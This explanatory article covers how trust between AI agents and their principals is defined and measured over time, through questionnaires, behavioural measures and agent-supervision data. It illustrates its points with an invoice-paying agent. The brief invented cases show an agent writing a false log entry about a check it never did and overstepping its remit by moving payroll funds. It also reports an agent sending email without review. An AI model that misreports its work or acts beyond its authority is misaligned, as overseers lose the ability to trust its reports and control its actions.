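# Measuring trust between AI agents and their principals over time

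## What trust in an AI agent means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Its principals are the people, organisations or other AI systems that it acts for and takes instructions from. Principals trust an agent when they expect it to serve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act or following its advice, whatever the principal's attitude towards it. Trustworthiness is the agent's actual competence and its disposition to act as its principals may rightly expect.

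Long before AI agents existed, organisational psychologists asked what it means for one employee to trust another. Engineers later asked the same about autopilots and factory controllers, partly because of accidents. Lee and See's review of that engineering work, *Trust in automation* (2004), begins with pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to intervene even as it crashed their Airbus A320. It also describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned, leaving it off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators can instead trust automation too little, with less dramatic results. In some paper mills, they rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

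### An agent that pays invoices

In an invented example, a firm that sells restaurant equipment uses an AI agent to pay the invoices it receives, about 300 a month. The agent checks each invoice against the order and the delivery note, then instructs the bank. It has four principals. The developer is the software company that built the agent and fixed the rules it follows for every customer. The operator is the firm, which gave the agent access to the bank account and requires a person to approve any payment above €5,000. The user is Ruth, an accounts clerk who gives the agent its daily instructions. The AI system that handles the firm's purchasing is also a principal, because it tells the invoice agent when goods have arrived and payment may go out.

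The suppliers are not principals, even though the agent reads what they write all day. If a supplier writes on an invoice that its bank details have changed, the agent should treat this as a claim to check, not an order.

The principals also stand to lose different things. The firm can lose money, while Ruth can lose her job over a payment she never saw. The question of whether "people" trust the agent therefore can't be answered until somebody specifies which people.

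### Willingness, attitude and good will

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor (the one who trusts) is willing because she expects the other to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can watch him or control what he does. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she does not trust if a powerful manager would punish him for harming her, since she then runs little risk. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, his staff can predict what he will do, but they still keep bad news from him.

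Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that person is uncertain of the outcome and vulnerable to it. The agent may be a machine or a person. They call trust an attitude because of a distinction they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who separated beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. A researcher who defined trust as behaviour would mistake the effect of this heavy workload for a lack of trust.

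Willingness is one link further along this chain than attitude, close to intention. Both definitions separate trust from the act of relying on the agent. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person takes a risk only when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives. Ruth might let the agent pay an €80 stationery bill without checking it but hold back a €4,000 payment for an oven, even though she trusts the agent equally in both cases. Attitude is the more useful definition for following trust over time, because the firm can change its approval limit overnight, and so change what Ruth does, without changing what she expects of the agent.

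In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. After a poisoning scare, people may keep buying food at the local shop because they have no choice, still relying on it but no longer trusting it. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's good will, and her first approximation is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. Trust can therefore be "betrayed, or at least let down". Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most later writers kept the idea of betrayal and forgot the milder idea of being let down. Being let down applies more easily to software.

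Philosophers have objected to using good will as the test of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects the main objections: people trust strangers without presuming good will, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. It is also unclear whether an AI agent has a will. Lee and See argued in 2004 that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people read motives into it anyway. That account suits an autopilot better than an agent that must choose among many ways of carrying out a loose instruction. Disposition is a workable substitute for good will, because one can test what an agent does when its instructions leave room for choice, or when nobody checks, without settling whether it cares about anyone.

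### Trusted to do what?

Trust involves a party who trusts, a party who is trusted, and something the second party is trusted with or trusted to do. The usual form is "A trusts B to do X", while in Baier's version A trusts B with some valued thing C. Mayer and colleagues likewise think nobody can answer the question "Do you trust them?" until it names a task, and they add that judgements of ability may not carry over from one task to a dissimilar one. Ruth, for example, may trust the agent to match invoices with orders but not to argue with a supplier about a late delivery.

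The third place also limits what the agent may do. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody entrusted him with the decoration. An invoice agent that moved money out of the payroll account to get an early-payment discount would make the same mistake.

A principal can also trust an agent's competence without trusting its intentions, or the reverse. Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for trusting someone: ability (skill within some domain), benevolence (wanting to do the trustor good apart from any profit) and integrity (adherence to principles the trustor finds acceptable). For automation, Lee and See list performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Ability and performance concern competence, while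 benevolence, integrity and purpose concern intentions. Process fits neither category well because, although Lee and See pair it with integrity, in a machine it is largely a matter of whether the algorithm suits the job.

Suppose the invoice agent misreads a scan and pays €4,100 where the firm owed €1,400. A month later it pays a false invoice for €2,700 and writes in its log that it had compared the invoice with a delivery note, which it never opened. The firm loses €2,700 each time. The misreading gives Ruth reason to doubt how the agent handles poor scans, but the false log entry gives her reason to doubt every log it has written. A long run of correct payments would not have warned her, because it is good evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of what the agent does when a false entry would save it a step.

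### Calibration and warranted trust

Calibration is the match between a principal's trust and the agent's trustworthiness, overall or task by task. Overtrust is more trust than the agent's trustworthiness supports, and undertrust is less. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but "undertrust" is the safer term because the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites evidence that distrust is a separate attitude, not just low trust. Trust can look well calibrated on average even when it is wrong for every type of task. For example, if the agent is excellent with domestic invoices and poor with foreign ones, but Ruth trusts it moderately with both, she undertrusts it with domestic invoices and overtrusts it with foreign ones.

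Researchers have measured the gap between trust and trustworthiness, which requires a measure of each. Closing the gap does not guarantee better work. The National Academies committee points to conflicting results on this and to one explanation, which is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. For example, Ruth gains little from knowing which scans the agent misreads if she misreads them too.

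Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, attend to where trust comes from. As Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, report their condition, trust is warranted when the trustworthiness of the system causes it. This suggests an experiment, and Benk and Sokol describe it as the typical one: researchers make the tool more or less trustworthy and measure whether people's reliance follows. Benk and Sokol treat "calibrated" and "warranted" as much the same. They can differ, since a principal may hold exactly the right amount of trust by luck. (Philosophers often use "warranted" more loosely, for trust that rests on good evidence or that happens to land on a trustworthy person.)

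Benk and Sokol themselves object that calibration presupposes a known right answer. There is one for whether an invoice's total is correct, but not for whether the firm should pay a struggling supplier early, because that depends on what the firm wants from the supplier in five years. Calibration is therefore sound for most of what the invoice agent does but doubtful for the rest.

### Three clerks

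Suppose the firm has closed the old payment system, so Ruth has to let the agent pay everything, though she expects trouble. Mayer and colleagues recognize that people may cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives. Ruth is vulnerable but not willingly so, she lacks the attitude that Lee and See describe, and for Baier she is in the same position as the shopper after the poisoning scare. Under all three definitions, she relies on the agent without trusting it. Yet the agent's records would show her delegating every payment.

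Her colleague Joan likes the agent and checks every payment before it leaves. The definitions are less helpful in her case. If she checks because she expects mistakes, she does not trust the agent to pay correctly, even though she likes it. If she checks because the auditors require it, she may trust it completely. Mayer and colleagues would count her monitoring as an absence of risk-taking, but they distinguish taking a risk from being willing to take it. Philosophers have not settled how monitoring relates to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that past a certain threshold more monitoring perhaps means less trust, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* leaves the question open. Whether Joan trusts the agent depends on why she checks, which a count of her checks does not reveal. Her checking may also slow the growth of trust. Mayer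 and colleagues note that people in organisations may attribute good conduct under strong controls to the controls and not to trustworthiness.

Miriam trusts the agent because it writes courteous, confident explanations. Suppose it is also very good at its work. Her trust then satisfies Lee and See's definition and is well calibrated, but it is unwarranted because it comes from the agent's prose rather than its accuracy. This does the firm no harm for now. If an update makes the agent worse at reading invoices without changing how it writes, Miriam will trust it as much as before, and that level of trust will now be overtrust.

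### What delegation adds

Much of the older theory concerns one party relying on another. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out much of what happens when agents write software, and sorts trust along two axes.

One axis of trust is autonomy. Trust is assistive when a human remains the main decision-maker, and delegated when the agent is responsible for changing code or running tools. For example, a developer who reads a patch for a failing test before accepting it needs the patch to be correct and to fit the surrounding code, and she will notice if it does not. If the agent commits the same patch without review, a subtle error may stay hidden until the software fails in use, so the severity of a failure matters most. Consistency also matters more, because the same agent will make the next decision unsupervised.

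The other axis is persistence. Process trust is trust that the agent will stay reliable over repeated rounds of generating, testing and revising. Propagated trust applies to products that other people or systems reuse after the interaction ends. V and colleagues take this idea from Ken Thompson, who pointed out in 1984 that anyone who runs a compiled program also relies on the compiler that produced it. In their example, a developer approves an architecture drawn up by one agent, and another agent writes code to it. The developer never rereads the architecture but still relies on it because the code is based on it.

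The four kinds overlap because they are the ends of two axes. Ruth's trust is assistive when the invoice agent drafts a list of payments for her to approve, and delegated when it pays on its own. If the two of them spend an afternoon reconciling a supplier's account, her trust in the agent across the successive corrections is process trust. Trust is propagated when the agent enters a supplier's bank details in the firm's records, because the entry will direct payments for years, and the accountant and the purchasing system will use it with no information about where it came from. V and colleagues designed this conceptual scheme for software and have not tested it on data, so applying it to payments is an extension. Unlike a definition built around two parties, it shows that an approval lasting a second can create exposure that lasts much longer.

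### Why time matters

At first, a principal has little to go on except her general readiness to trust and what others have told her. Her trust then changes with results. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, each outcome changes how the trustor sees the other's ability, benevolence and integrity, and these perceptions set her trust for the next occasion. The grounds of trust may develop in a different order for people and machines. Close relationships between people often begin with predictability and end in faith, whereas Lee and See report experiments by Muir and Moray in which operators began with faith in the automation after reading a description of its purpose, and judged its predictability later. The National Academies committee therefore wants researchers to treat trust as a process that develops over many interactions, and not only as the cause of a single decision to rely.

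The agent, its work and its principal can all change while the agent's track record builds up. The developer may replace the model under the invoice agent. The firm may begin to buy from abroad, so that the agent meets currencies and tax rules unlike anything in its training, a mismatch that engineers call concept drift. Ruth may leave, and her successor inherits the agent without the experience. A principal who stays may come to want something else, and Benk and Sokol warn that the AI itself may alter a user's beliefs, preferences or goals, and so change the standard by which the user judges it. If the agent has paid 400 domestic invoices correctly, Ruth has good grounds to trust that version of it with domestic invoices. After an update, she may have to decide, without any new evidence, how much those 400 payments count towards trusting it with its first foreign invoice.

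## Asking principals how much they trust an agent

The firm can ask Ruth how much she trusts the updated agent. Most researchers measure stated trust, which is the trust people report when asked. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. They also give the main argument for asking, which is that a record of what people do measures only their reliance.

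### Building and scoring a questionnaire

Bonnie Muir asked the people in her experiments how far they could predict what the machine would do, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with future situations, and how much they trusted it overall. Comparing the first three answers with the fourth shows which basis for trust matters most at each stage of experience. Muir and Neville Moray found that operators began with faith in automation. The four questions are quick to answer, but each basis is measured by only one of them, so a careless answer can change the result.

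The most common trust questionnaire in AI research has 12 items. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues introduced it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) and published it in a journal in 2000. They grouped similar words that people link with trust and distrust, then wrote statements from the groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable".

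To get a single score, the researcher reverses the five distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, then averages all 12. This treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, as Jian and colleagues concluded they were after finding a strong negative correlation between them. Other researchers leave the answers as they are and report separate averages for trust and distrust.

Moritz Körber's 2019 questionnaire has 19 statements and measures several grounds for trust separately. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about people and robots, lists the statements in *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). "The system works reliably" is about the system's competence, and "The developers are trustworthy" is about its developers. "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems" measures how wary the respondent is of automation in general. If Ruth's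 total is low, her scores on the separate parts can show whether she doubts the agent, its developers or automation in general.

### Consistent answers and what they measure

A questionnaire is reliable, in the statistical sense, if it gives consistent results. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised items equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. If r is 0.5, four items give an alpha of 0.80 and twelve give 0.92. A long questionnaire can therefore have a higher alpha than a short one even if its items are no more strongly correlated.

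Factor structure is how the items group together. If people who give a high answer to one item tend to do the same on certain others, factor analysis attributes the shared variation to an underlying factor. An item's loading is how strongly it is linked to that factor. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) uses factor analysis on a new scale for AI agents, on which respondents mark a point between two opposite words. It starts with 33 items and keeps those that load above 0.4 on one factor and below 0.3 on every other. The 27 remaining items form two groups, which the paper labels cognitive trust and affective trust. Cognitive trust has the larger effect on general trust.

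The two groups of items have alphas of 0.98 and 0.96, which suggests that many of the items are nearly the same question. The split between affective and cognitive trust is more useful. Miriam, who trusts the invoice agent for its courteous prose, might score higher on affective than on cognitive trust, and her employer would then know that her trust did not come from the agent's accuracy.

A questionnaire can produce consistent answers without measuring trust. Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. To test it, researchers check whether scores rise when the agent becomes more trustworthy, agree with other measures of trust, and differ from measures of other things, such as familiarity. Many trust questionnaires have had little of this testing. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found that Jian and colleagues had tested words,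 while the final scale consists of statements. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements during the scale's development, and they thought that the groups of words on which the scale was based matched those for trust between humans.

Questionnaires also define trust differently. Some treat it as a belief or an expectation, others as a willingness, and a few as reliance itself. Scharowski and colleagues add that some questionnaires measure how capable or benevolent a system seems, which is a reason to trust it rather than trust itself. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compares the Jian scale with one that Chancey and colleagues adapted from an older questionnaire to fit Lee and See's theory, and finds that the two scales measure different constructs. If one team finds that an update raised trust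 and another finds that it did not, they may have used different questionnaires.

### Whether distrust is separate

In an invented example, Ruth and the firm's accountant both fill in the Jian scale. Ruth thinks the agent is clumsy but honest, so her trust answers average 3 and her distrust answers 2. The accountant thinks it is capable but sly, and his averages are 5 and 4.8. Both sets of answers combine to a single score of 4.25, even though Ruth's doubts are a reason to get better scans and the accountant's are a reason to audit the logs.

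Validation studies favour scoring trust and distrust separately. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) recounts a 2008 factor analysis by Spain and colleagues, in which trust and distrust formed separate but related factors. Scharowski and colleagues then ran the first full validation of the scale for AI, with 1,485 participants who observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated both. A single-factor model fitted the answers poorly, and only a model with separate factors for trust and distrust reached acceptable quality. Including untrustworthy AI mattered because an earlier test had used only a trustworthy system for valuing property, which gave people little reason for distrust. However, the participants only observed the interactions, so they had less to lose than Ruth does, and the definition of trust requires that a person could be harmed.

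It is harder to say whether the second factor is distrust. Every distrust statement in the Jian scale is negative and every trust statement is positive. People often answer negative statements differently from positive ones whatever the topic, and this habit alone can produce a second factor. Scharowski and colleagues argue that the difference is real, citing the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who associated distrust with stronger and more negative emotions, and brain-imaging studies that link trust and distrust to different regions. The statements also differ in subject, since several distrust statements concern intentions while many trust statements concern competence. To separate these explanations, researchers would need positive and negative statements about both subjects. Until then, reporting two scores is safer, because a reader can combine two scores but cannot recover them from one.

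The wording may also push scores upwards. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original version of the Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings. One possible reason is that the scale has more trust statements than distrust statements. Someone who gives every statement a 6 out of habit reveals nothing about the agent, but her single score is 4.33, above the midpoint of 4. This effect is small and may not be the cause of the skew they found.

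A skew is most misleading when somebody reads a score on its own. If Ruth scores 5, the firm cannot conclude that her trust is above the middle. If she scores 5 before an update and 4 after it, the same bias probably affects both scores, so the fall is still evidence that her trust dropped. This comparison works only if the wording stays the same. Researchers alter the questionnaires they borrow in more than half of publications, according to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They rarely check that the altered version still works.

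### Asking again and again

To follow a principal's trust over time, somebody has to ask about it repeatedly. The invoice agent pays about 300 invoices a month, so if Ruth rated all 12 statements on the Jian scale after each payment, she would give 3,600 ratings a month. She would soon stop reading the statements. Interrupting someone with a questionnaire during driving or space flight could also be dangerous. A log of Ruth's approvals would take none of her time, but it would record her reliance rather than her trust. Asking a single question is a compromise, though Scharowski and colleagues consider single items less suitable for a complex attitude such as trust.

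Questions can also change the attitude they are supposed to measure. Ruth may never have wondered whether the agent is deceptive until she reads the question on a questionnaire. She might then read the agent's logs more closely, and her next answers would partly reflect the first questionnaire. Researchers can estimate this effect by questioning one group throughout and another only at the end, then comparing the final answers.

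The meaning of an item can shift too. In her first week, Ruth may take "The system is reliable" to mean that the software doesn't crash. Six months later, she may take it to mean that the agent handles foreign tax correctly. She could answer 5 both times even though her view of the agent has changed completely. Her score can also rise without her expecting any more of the agent. One of the seven trust statements in the Jian scale is "I am familiar with the system". If her answer to it climbs from 1 to 7 and her other answers stay the same, her single score rises by half a point.

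Statisticians look for such shifts with tests of measurement invariance, which check whether each item keeps the same relation to the underlying factor from one occasion to the next. These tests need many respondents, so a firm with only one principal, such as Ruth, would do better to ask her what she had in mind when she answered.

### Reading trust from conversation

Some researchers have tried to estimate trust from how people talk to an agent. Li (2023), in *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, had 24 participants each carry out 12 tasks on the system that removes carbon dioxide from a simulated space station. A conversational agent called Bucky advised them. Its advice was always right in half the tasks and right only 20% of the time in the rest. After each task, Bucky asked six questions, including how the participant would describe its performance, and the participant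 then filled in the Jian scale.

Li trained models to predict the questionnaire score from the words and sound of the spoken answers. The best model, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees), used both and accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. Its most important inputs were how positive the wording was, adjusted for negations such as "not", and several properties of the voice, including the resonances that distinguish vowels.

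Li tested each model only on people whose answers had not been used to train it, so the model could not succeed by recognising a voice. The model also did more than tell good advice from bad, since the difference in average trust between the reliable agent (5.78) and the unreliable one (4.37) accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. However, Li excluded answers with no emotional wording and the replies to one factual question, which left only 810 of 1,806 recordings, so the method gives no estimate of trust for most of what people said.

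In this experiment Bucky stopped to ask six questions after every task, which is at odds with Li's presentation of conversation as an unobtrusive measure. Participants may also have answered more politely because they were answering the agent itself. Agreement between the conversational measure and a questionnaire doesn't establish that either measures trust. Li reversed the distrust answers and combined them with the others, so the model learned to predict a single score of the kind Scharowski and colleagues found inadequate.

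*AIs Capture Trust Cues*, in Communications of the ACM, describes VizTrust, a tool by Xin Wang of Binghamton University and her colleagues that estimates users' trust without the extra questions. Several language models rate the user's trust at each turn of a conversation on competence, benevolence, integrity and predictability, and a dashboard shows where the ratings change. A survey at the end of the conversation could not identify the turn at which trust fell. But the article reports no comparison with users' own ratings, so the scores are so far only the language models' interpretation of the conversation.

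VizTrust treats longer prompts as a sign that the user is more open to engaging with the AI. This could easily be wrong, because a user who has begun to doubt the agent may also write at length to spell out what it must not do.

### Students and an agent that sends email

Most trust questionnaires predate agents that carry out everyday tasks with little supervision. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5 on seven single items that the researchers had written for the study, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the average ratings for three of the seven items.

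| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to the students first, and all 20 mentioned this when asked what was confusing or risky. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work well enough but regrets that it acted without permission. The reaction was milder in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised that the agent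 had saved a file.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, not because the stakes were high. The submission check had higher stakes but caused no such fall. In that task, though, the agent only identified a file, and the student could check the answer before submitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. All the students also did the tasks in the same order, so the email may have been their first surprise. A version of OpenClaw that showed drafts might have produced quite different ratings.

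Some of the fall in trust may reflect the quality of the agent's work rather than regret. Most students thought the email's content was adequate or good, but they rated the agent less successful on the email than on any other task.

The gap between trust and the wish to approve is the more informative result. Even for the email, trust was slightly above the middle of the scale, while the wish to approve was close to the maximum. A student can expect the agent to write a good email and still want to approve it before it is sent in her name. The wording of the questions about control also mattered. Ratings of whether the agent should ask first differed sharply between tasks, but ratings of how much supervision it required did not differ significantly, so a survey with only the supervision item would have missed the difference.

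### Fourteen per cent and 74 per cent

Two consulting firms have published figures that seem to contradict each other. According to EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026), only 14% of 1,000 UK consumers would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous, agent-led systems. Wright, Oteh and colleagues surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries for the Accenture report *Talk to my AI agent* (2026), and 74% would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them.

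Press coverage made the conflict look worse. The headline on Hale (2026) in *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* left out the purchase, so people seemed to trust the agent more than their best friend with everything. TechRadar's *'Trust is not keeping pace with technological capability'* summarized EY's "comfortable relying on" as "would trust". Someone can trust an agent to find a cheap kettle and still be uncomfortable with one that acts without supervision.

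Accenture's figure is also a comparison, so it doesn't measure how much people trust an agent. Suppose a person would trust her best friend very little to choose her car insurance, perhaps because the friend means well but knows nothing about insurance. If she would trust an agent slightly more, she is counted in the 74%.

The two firms' results are much closer when they ask about similar tasks. Wright and colleagues report that 32% of consumers would let an agent choose a product within set limits, with the consumer approving the choice before payment, and that 9% would let it complete purchases on its own. For groceries, medicines and household products, 8.6% were open to autonomous purchasing. For its global report, *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), EY asked 18,152 people in 23 markets about particular situations. For online shopping for household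 items, 19% preferred autonomous AI, about twice the share Wright and colleagues found, although EY's headline was more pessimistic.

Support for autonomy in EY's global survey also varied widely by task, from 36% for redeeming discounts and loyalty offers to 14% for investment decisions. In the previous six months, 16% of respondents had used AI that acted on their behalf, which may be further than some of them would say they were comfortable going. Part of the remaining gap between EY's and Accenture's results may come from differences in their samples, and part from the options they offered. EY's respondents chose between autonomous AI, AI as an assistant and no AI at all. Accenture's scale of delegation included an intermediate step, at which the agent chooses and the consumer approves, that had no obvious equivalent in EY's list.

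## Inferring trust from approvals, interruptions and delegation

A behavioural measure infers trust from what a principal does, such as approving an agent's actions, interrupting it or delegating work to it. Ruth would not have to fill in anything, and what she lets the agent do with the firm's money may be better evidence of her trust than what she says about the agent. But approving a payment is a form of reliance, and people rely on things for many reasons besides trust. Experimenters can remove some of those reasons in a laboratory. Logs of working agents record millions of decisions, but the people making them may be tired, rushed or without an alternative to the agent.

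### The trust game

The best-known behavioural measure of trust comes from an economics experiment between people. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, paired strangers in separate rooms and gave each of them $10. The sender chose how much of her $10 to pass to the receiver, and the experimenters tripled it. The receiver then chose how much to send back, and the game ended. If the sender passes $5, the receiver has $25. If he then returns $7, she finishes with $12 and he finishes with $18, but if he returns nothing, she finishes with only $5.

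The amount sent measures the sender's trust. Each pair played once and in complete anonymity, so the receiver had no reputation to protect, no contract to honour and no punishment to fear. If both players care only about money and know this about each other, the receiver will keep everything. The sender can foresee this, so she should send nothing.

Only two of the 32 senders in a trust experiment sent nothing, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a university summary of the study. On average, senders passed $5.16 and got back about 50 cents less than that. Five passed the full $10. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the sender had passed.

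Berg and colleagues then showed a new group a report of what the first 32 pairs had done. The new senders passed $5.36 on average, hardly more than before, but their receivers returned more, and senders made an average profit of $1.10. The report seems to have affected the receivers' behavior more than the amount senders passed, which was the measure of trust.

The amount sent may also include some generosity. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that senders also lost money on average in many later experiments, so sending would be a bad investment if they only wanted a return. To estimate the generosity, economists run a dictator game, which is the same except that the receiver can't send anything back. If people gave $3 in the dictator game and $5 in the trust game (invented figures), only $2 of the $5 would depend on expecting a return.

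In a trust game with an AI agent, the sender would have little reason to be generous, so generosity would be less likely to be mistaken for trust. But software has no use for money, so the experimenters would have to build in some temptation to keep it. The game is more useful here as a model for a good behavioural measure, because the sender can always keep her money, knows exactly how much she is risking, and chooses an amount instead of clicking yes or no.

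### Following a machine's advice

Many experiments on advice ask for the same judgement twice. The participant gives an estimate, sees the machine's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is how far she moves towards the machine's estimate, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ruth expects next month's invoices to total €40,000. The agent predicts €48,000, and she revises her figure to €41,600. She has moved €1,600 out of a possible €8,000, so the weight of advice is 0.2. It would be 0 if she had ignored the agent and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

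A weight of 0.2 may reflect high self-confidence rather than low trust in the agent. Suppose Ruth wants the most accurate blend of the two estimates, and thinks both are unbiased and their errors are unrelated. She should then give the agent a weight of h² / (h² + a²), where h is the typical error she expects from herself and a is the typical error she expects from the agent. If she expects errors of €1,000 from herself and €2,000 from the agent, the formula gives 0.2. It also gives 0.2 if she expects €2,000 and €4,000, even though she then thinks the agent is much less accurate. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by also asking how confident she is in her own estimate.

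The measure fails when the person and the machine agree. If Ruth and the agent both say €40,000, the denominator is zero, and the experimenter learns nothing about her trust. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which half the people ignore the advice and half adopt it outright has the same average weight, 0.5, as a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice.

When the answer is a choice rather than a number, researchers can count how often people switch to the machine's answer. Suppose Ruth and the agent each sort 50 invoices into expense categories and disagree about 20 of them. If she then adopts the agent's category for 12 of the 20, her switch rate is 60%. Her final answers match the agent's on 42 of the 50 invoices, or 84%, but 30 of those already matched before she saw the agent's answers.

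In 2025, Esposito, Desolda and Lanzilotti, in *Toward a Human-Centered Metric for Evaluating Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed a related measure that openly uses reliance as a proxy for trust. They argue that questionnaires are open to bias, for instance because people may judge a whole experience by its most intense moment and its end, and that user tests are hard to repeat over time. Their metric is the probability that a person makes a decision after seeing the AI's answer, minus the probability that she makes it on her own:

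T = p(human decision | AI decision) − p(human decision)

T runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is supposed to mean that the person does not rely on the AI. In the paper's invented example, doctors diagnose pneumonia in four of ten chest X-rays. After seeing the AI's classifications, they diagnose it in nine, so T is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

T can miss a great deal of reliance when it is computed from totals like these. Suppose the doctors diagnose pneumonia in four of ten X-rays before seeing the AI's answers and in four afterwards. T is then 0, even if they withdrew all four original diagnoses and made four new ones, reversing eight of their ten answers because of the AI. A switch rate would detect those reversals. The sign of T is also confusing, because a rise of 0.5 in "pneumonia" is a fall of 0.5 in "no pneumonia".

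Esposito and his co-authors acknowledge that they have not validated or tested the metric. They plan to compare it with trust questionnaires, although they proposed it because those questionnaires are biased.

Weight of advice, the switch rate and the before-and-after form of T all require the person to answer before seeing the AI's advice. These measures suit a diagnosis better than an agent's work. A developer whose coding agent asks to run a command has probably not written down the command she would have run herself. Researchers who study agents therefore tend to look at how people supervise the agents.

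### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

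Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping), while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Auto-approval alone would suggest that experience increases trust, while interruptions, if counted as distrust, would suggest that it reduces trust.

Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop one under way, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company suggests that the gradual rise in auto-approval reflects a steady build-up of trust, and it takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching.

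The company also gives reasons for caution. Since manual approval was the default at the time, some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users who always wanted more autonomy and eventually changed the setting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Nearly all the sessions involve software, which is easy to test before release, so people may shift to this kind of supervision more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. People who disliked the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody's trust increased.

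People also interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with distrust. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases the user had received enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% the user wanted something different from before. If Ruth stops the invoice agent because a supplier has just phoned to cancel an order, she is correcting its information and may think its work is excellent.

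A low rate of human involvement can be just as misleading. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. They are unlikely to have trusted the agents more with harder work. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

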